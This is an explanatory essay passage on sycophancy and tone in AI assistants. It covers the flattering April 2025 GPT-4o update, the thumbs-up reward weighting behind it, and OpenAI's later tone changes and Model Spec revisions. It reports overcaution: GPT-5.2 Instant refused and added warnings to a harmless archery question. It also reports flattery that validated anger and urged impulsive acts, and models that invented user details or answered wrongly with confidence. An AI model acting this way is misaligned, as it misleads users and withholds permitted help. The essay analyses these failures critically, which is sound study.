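In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim et al., 2026), most participants who were offered several response styles preferred the sycophantic one. They chose it because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

### Separating warmth from agreement

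These results do not show that warmth and accuracy inherently conflict. The warm answer about antibiotics is accurate, and so were GPT-4o's warm rewrites, if it followed its instructions. The warmth study's title changed from "makes them less reliable" in the preprint to the more cautious "can reduce accuracy" in the journal. The study also states that other ways of making a model warm might not have the same effect.

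Whether a conflict appears also depends on how researchers measure sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* counts emotional validation as a sign of it, so "it's natural to want something that will clear yours up" would probably count against an answer that goes on to correct the user. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, score the two separately. Suppose a user with a cold is worried about missing work and expects antibiotics to help:

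| | Acknowledges the worry | Ignores the worry |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the mistake | "It's stressful to miss work. Antibiotics won't help with a cold, though." | "Antibiotics don't work on colds." |
| Accepts the mistake | "It's stressful to miss work. Antibiotics should get you back soon." | "Yes, antibiotics should help." |

In Shi and colleagues' third set of results, training models to be warm on test-like questions barely reduced their accuracy. They also gained less warmth than models trained on conversations, at least on a test of answers to mental-health questions, so the training may have preserved accuracy partly because it changed their manner less. The training also made all three models less honest on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

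Matching the tone to the task reduced that problem. Shi and colleagues trained other copies on direct answers to mathematics questions, professional answers to medical ones, firm answers to users seeking agreement, and warm answers to people in distress. All three models were 7 to 29 points more honest under pressure than the uniformly warm versions, but they were not consistently more accurate on factual questions. Sycophancy also remained very high. Llama resisted the user's opinion in only about 10% of cases, up from 4%.

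*ELEPHANT* tests more direct ways to reduce validation. Instructing models to validate less "when it is appropriate" tended to remove validation everywhere or hardly change it. It worked better to train Llama 8B to prefer validating answers only where people had given them. Before training, the model validated users 58 points more often than people did in disputes where the user was at fault. Training eliminated that gap, but the model was still much more likely than people to accept the user's framing. A model can therefore stop offering sympathy where people would not and still reason from a mistaken premise.

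Sustained conversations remain difficult even for newer models. Pulipaka and colleagues had an AI-simulated user put pressure on eight widely used models over five messages, in 500 scenarios. The models tended to give in or, when instructed to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive. The scenarios are harder than ordinary use because the researchers wrote two versions of each and favoured the one that another model had failed. The results still show that instructing a model to be accurate can make it less warm, just as instructing it to be warm can make it less accurate.

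## Complaints about tone and how developers responded

Developers often change the tone of an assistant that millions of people already use, but they rarely publish controlled experiments on the effects. Complaints and release notes are therefore weaker evidence than the studies of tutors and advice, but they show what annoys people over months of ordinary use, which a two-message experiment can't. ChatGPT is the best-documented case because OpenAI has explained several of the changes to its tone.

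### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained about flattery. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user wrote that the model gave "absurd, unearned praise" and called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

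OpenAI trained the April update with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

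Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

frank answer = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.3w

The frank answer scores higher until w reaches one third, and then the flattering one does. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even if neither signal's score for either answer changes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, and the thumbs buttons let any user act as an evaluator.

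OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem, and none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on live users) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

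This is the same gap between how much people like answers and how the answers otherwise affect them, but across a whole product. A person who rates one answer can't report the effect of a month of praise. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since committed to treating personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B results are good.

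### Too cold, then too sympathetic

Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that OpenAI meant to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested because they found GPT-5 cold and missed GPT-4o's manner, so OpenAI kept the old model available to paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. According to Silberling, it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it was removed, and it was at the centre of lawsuits over self-harm and delusional behaviour. Users' attachment to a model is therefore poor evidence that its manner is good for them. But the spring and summer complaints are compatible, since some people may dislike praise and others coldness, and one person could easily want sympathy without exaggerated praise.

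OpenAI then adjusted the tone repeatedly. The table draws on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and, for October, on Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
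| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and refusals, less overbearing |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, fewer overlong or bullet-heavy answers |
| 29 October | GPT-6 | More concise, less flattering |

The first two changes came 19 days apart and seem to have opposite aims. Flattery was still a problem 18 months after the GPT-4o episode, though OpenAI doesn't say how severe. The October change applied to people on the free and cheapest plans and those who had not signed in. On the Plus and Pro plans, it applied only to the fallback model used after a user reaches the message limit, so two people asking GPT-6 the same question may now get different amounts of flattery.

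### "You're not broken"

The March release is the most useful for studying politeness because OpenAI published pairs of answers from the old and new models. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company conceded that GPT-5.2 Instant could seem "cringe", by which it meant overbearing or making "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions".

One of its examples is the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant began its answer, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The user had not mentioned being broken. They might have been sad, but they might also have been annoyed with the city or curious about its ratio of men to women.

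Telling a user "you're not broken" is an attempt at positive politeness, since it shows that the assistant thinks well of them. It backfires because people rarely deny something unless somebody might believe it. An employee whose manager says "Nobody thinks you took the money" will start to wonder who does. Likewise, "you're not broken" suggests that the question sounded like it came from someone who fears they are, which threatens the positive face the reassurance was supposed to protect.

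The sentence may relieve a user who does have this fear. Whether it is worth including depends on how common such users are. If one in five people who ask the question have the fear, the sentence is worth including only if it comforts each of them more than four times as much as it annoys each of the others. An assistant that waits for the user to mention the worry avoids annoying the others, but it will sometimes fail to reassure a person who needed it.

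The same problem could arise with the antibiotics question. "You're not stupid for thinking antibiotics would help" introduces an insult to reject it, while "A lot of people think antibiotics work on colds" protects the user's face by accurately presenting the mistake as common.

OpenAI says the new model "jumps straight into the answer" without the unhelpful statement. That is only partly true:

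| | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening reassurance | "you're not broken" | Many people struggle, usually not because "there's something wrong with them" |
| Later reassurance | "None of those mean you're unlovable." | "Not a personal failure." |
| Possible causes on the user's side | Dating in too narrow a circle, meeting people in the wrong places, choosing the same unavailable type | Almost none |
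| Claims about the user | May want "something deeper" than the average local | Tends to want authenticity, respect and depth, and is moving to New York soon |

The new opening still raises the same possibility, but refers to "them" instead of "you". Brown and Levinson count avoiding "you" as a form of negative politeness, and here it lets a user who has no such worry read the sentence as about somebody else. This is probably an improvement, though a smaller one than OpenAI's comment implies.

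In other ways the new answer may be worse. It attributes the user's difficulty to the city, timing, the people they meet and chance, and adds that dating there is harder for "high-quality people". The old answer, from GPT-5.2 Instant, had a more irritating tone but listed some things the user could change, so a person who keeps meeting partners in the same narrow circle would learn more from it. Removing a condescending phrase does not make an answer more candid, and here the flattery seems to have increased.

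The new model also described how the user talks about relationships and mentioned a coming move, although the published question contains neither. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model drew on memories of earlier chats or made these details up. If they came from memory, they might be correct, but some users would still be startled to find their plans in an answer to a one-line question.

### Fewer caveats

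The complaint about assumptions covered users' intent as well as their emotions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant began by refusing to help anyone hit a real target at long range, listed the kinds of help it considered safe, and asked whether the request was for a game, a story, a physics lesson or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help and asked for the arrow's mass and speed.

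The old answer implied that the user might want to hurt somebody. This threatens a hobbyist's or novelist's positive face, because it questions their motives, and their negative face, because it restricts what they may ask. They could easily respond with reactance. The answer also contained no sympathy, which shows that an assistant can be presumptuous without being warm.

GPT-5.3 Instant kept some qualifications. After calculating that an arrow could fly about 845 metres without air resistance, it noted that real arrows reach only 200 to 350 metres, which helps the user judge how far to trust the number. OpenAI describes the release as reducing "unnecessary" caveats, and the one dropped in this example, about the user's character, was unnecessary.

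It is hard to tell whether that holds generally, because the release also made the model more accurate. In areas such as medicine, law and finance, OpenAI reports 26.8% fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) when the model could search the web and 19.7% fewer when it could not. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reductions were 22.5% with search and 9.6% without. These are relative figures, and the company does not give the original rates. For example, a 26.8% cut would lower an error rate of 10% to about 7.3%.

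A model that makes fewer errors can express uncertainty less often, but only if its remaining hedges fall on its remaining errors, which OpenAI's figures don't measure. In another of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.2 Instant was asked about the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 off-season. It named Juan Soto's deal with the New York Mets, which was from the previous off-season, and expressed no doubt. The same model had surrounded its answer to a harmless physics question with warnings. Its caveats were in the wrong places, and cutting them everywhere would not have corrected the baseball answer.

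Both models ended their baseball answers by offering to continue, and the new model used "an interesting signal about MLB's next phase" as a teaser. Thirteen days after the launch, OpenAI released an update to reduce such teasers. A phrase like "If you want, I can also…" is polite in form because it leaves the choice to the user, but it can start to feel like pressure to keep chatting when it ends every answer.

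OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT's style in some languages, including Japanese and Korean, "can sound stilted or overly literal", but didn't say why. Models may carry English habits of politeness into languages that mark social relationships differently, as the tests of Persian taarof suggest. If so, a change that English-speaking users asked for could do little for others or even make things worse. For example, a blunter opening that English speakers find refreshing may sound rude in Japanese.

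### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The early 2025 version made the default style "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. It was also meant to make models less agreeable, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o a little over two months later. *SpecEval* (2025) uses the episode as an example of the gap between a developer's written rules and its models' behaviour.

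By October 2025 the Spec contained many default instructions on style. OpenAI (2025) explained that a model could in theory work out from general principles whether a request for code calls for an explanation or just the code, but that doing so each time would be impractical and would make its behaviour less predictable. To avoid paternalism, OpenAI also let context override many of these defaults. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing.

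A year later the company removed most of this guidance. The revision of 29 October 2026 organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions give no guidance.

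In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to part of the change, pointing out that OpenAI removed or demoted passages on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity as though they were matters of style. On this view, kindness affects what an assistant tells people as well as how it phrases it. Of the two warm antibiotics answers, only the accurate one is kind in both content and phrasing.

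The larger disagreement is about whether models can judge what style a person wants. If they can, fixed rules get in the way, but if they can't, removing the rules makes their mistakes harder to predict. GPT-5.2's reply to the dating question showed bad judgment, but the detailed guidance was still in force at the time, so written rules did not prevent the mistake.

In passages on condescension that Mowshowitz quotes, the new Spec warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and, at the other extreme, one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should leave the decision to them. The same approach would suit a user with leftover antibiotics.

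*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains another OpenAI rule, that a model should distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred. OpenAI wrote the rule about memory and context, but it also applies to "you're not broken". A model that infers a fear of being unlovable should not treat that guess as something the user said.

Under the brief rules on candour and hedging, models should be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about. They may argue for one side when a user explicitly asks, but they should not assume a user wants this merely because the user would like to hear it, as Newsroom America reports. A model may therefore adapt its style, but not the substance of its answer, to what it guesses the user prefers. This distinction works for vocabulary and length but is less clear for reassurance, because saying "it wasn't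 your fault" makes a claim as well as setting a tone.

Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The document asks Claude to avoid even white lies, to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to be tactful without being vague or misleading. It treats needless caveats, unrequested moralising and condescension about people's ability to decide for themselves as faults rather than safe choices. In Mowshowitz's view, however, OpenAI relies on rules of action, while Anthropic relies on character and virtue. In principle, a model with good character could handle cases that no rule mentions, but it would be harder to say which instruction it had broken when it got the tone wrong.

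Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and it has asked members of the public where they disagree with it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Anthropic's study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, which would include a question about finding love in San Francisco. Anthropic calls these two subjects exceptions, so the rates were lower elsewhere.

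### How much complaints can show

People who complain are not a random sample of users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI. Suppose 1% of them hated a new tone and one in a hundred of those posted about it, while 10% liked it and one in ten thousand of those posted. Developers would see 50,000 hostile posts and 5,000 friendly ones, even though ten times as many users liked the tone as hated it.

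Complaints can identify a real fault, since the argument against "you're not broken" doesn't depend on how many people object to the phrase. But they can't show how common the fault is. OpenAI says it "heard feedback" about GPT-5.2 Instant but gives no figures for how many users disliked the tone or how often the model used such phrases.

Its examples have a similar weakness. The company chose four questions, published one answer from each model to each question, and commented on which was better. Readers can't tell whether these pairs are typical. They may well be the most flattering to the new model. If so, the reassurance and guesswork left in the dating answer are stronger evidence that the problem remains. A fairer test would draw questions at random from real conversations and have people judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

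The releases also changed several things at once. GPT-5.3 Instant had a new tone, refused less, used web results differently and made fewer factual errors. If users were happier with it, any of these changes could have been the reason. Similarly, OpenAI could not say with confidence which of the changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o had caused the flattery.

Data on how people use assistants can show where tone matters, but not which tone people want. In 2025, OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than a year earlier, but this doesn't show that they wanted more sympathy. To find out, a researcher could ask randomly chosen users about their recent conversations, with separate questions about sympathy, praise, length and directness, because a complaint that an assistant is "too nice" could be about any of the first three. The researcher would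 also need to ask again after a few weeks, because a good first impression may not last, as with the GPT-4o update.

### Tone settings

When users disagree about tone, developers can let them choose. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised a choice of personalities. By January 2026, ChatGPT users could select a base style and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. They could already write custom instructions.

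The mood-logging experiment gives this remedy some support, since no single chatbot suited everyone. A setting is also more respectful of negative face than a guess about what the user wants, because the user makes the decision and can reverse it.

But a setting helps only the people who use it. A newcomer who finds the assistant patronising may leave before discovering the menu, so the default still matters. The same person may want sympathy about a diagnosis and none about a spreadsheet, so a fixed level of warmth would not suit both. The 2026 Spec addresses part of this problem by telling models not to treat a request made in one situation as a permanent preference, as Cornelißen reports. It also says that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, which is a demanding standard for an assistant that adapts its tone without being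 asked.

Warmth settings may make answers less accurate, as instructions to be warm sometimes did in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests. If ChatGPT's setting works by adding a similar instruction, a user who turns warmth up could also get more mistakes, without having agreed to that. OpenAI could test this by asking the same factual questions at every level of the setting, and could publish the error rates.

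Users may also choose what pleases them over what helps them, as most people did when researchers offered them a sycophantic style. A setting for a friendly tone is easy to defend, but one that also made the assistant agree more would let users turn off the corrections they most need. The Spec's distinction between style and substance matters most here, and developers have to test whether their settings change only style.

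Warmth is the wrong setting to adjust for some complaints. Someone who turns it down to get rid of "you're not broken" may also lose sympathy they would have welcomed, and changing the setting would not have improved the suspicious answer about archery. Both responses bothered people because they made assumptions about them. A custom instruction such as "Don't comment on my feelings or motives unless I bring them up" addresses the complaint more directly, though a user would probably have to be annoyed several times before thinking of it.
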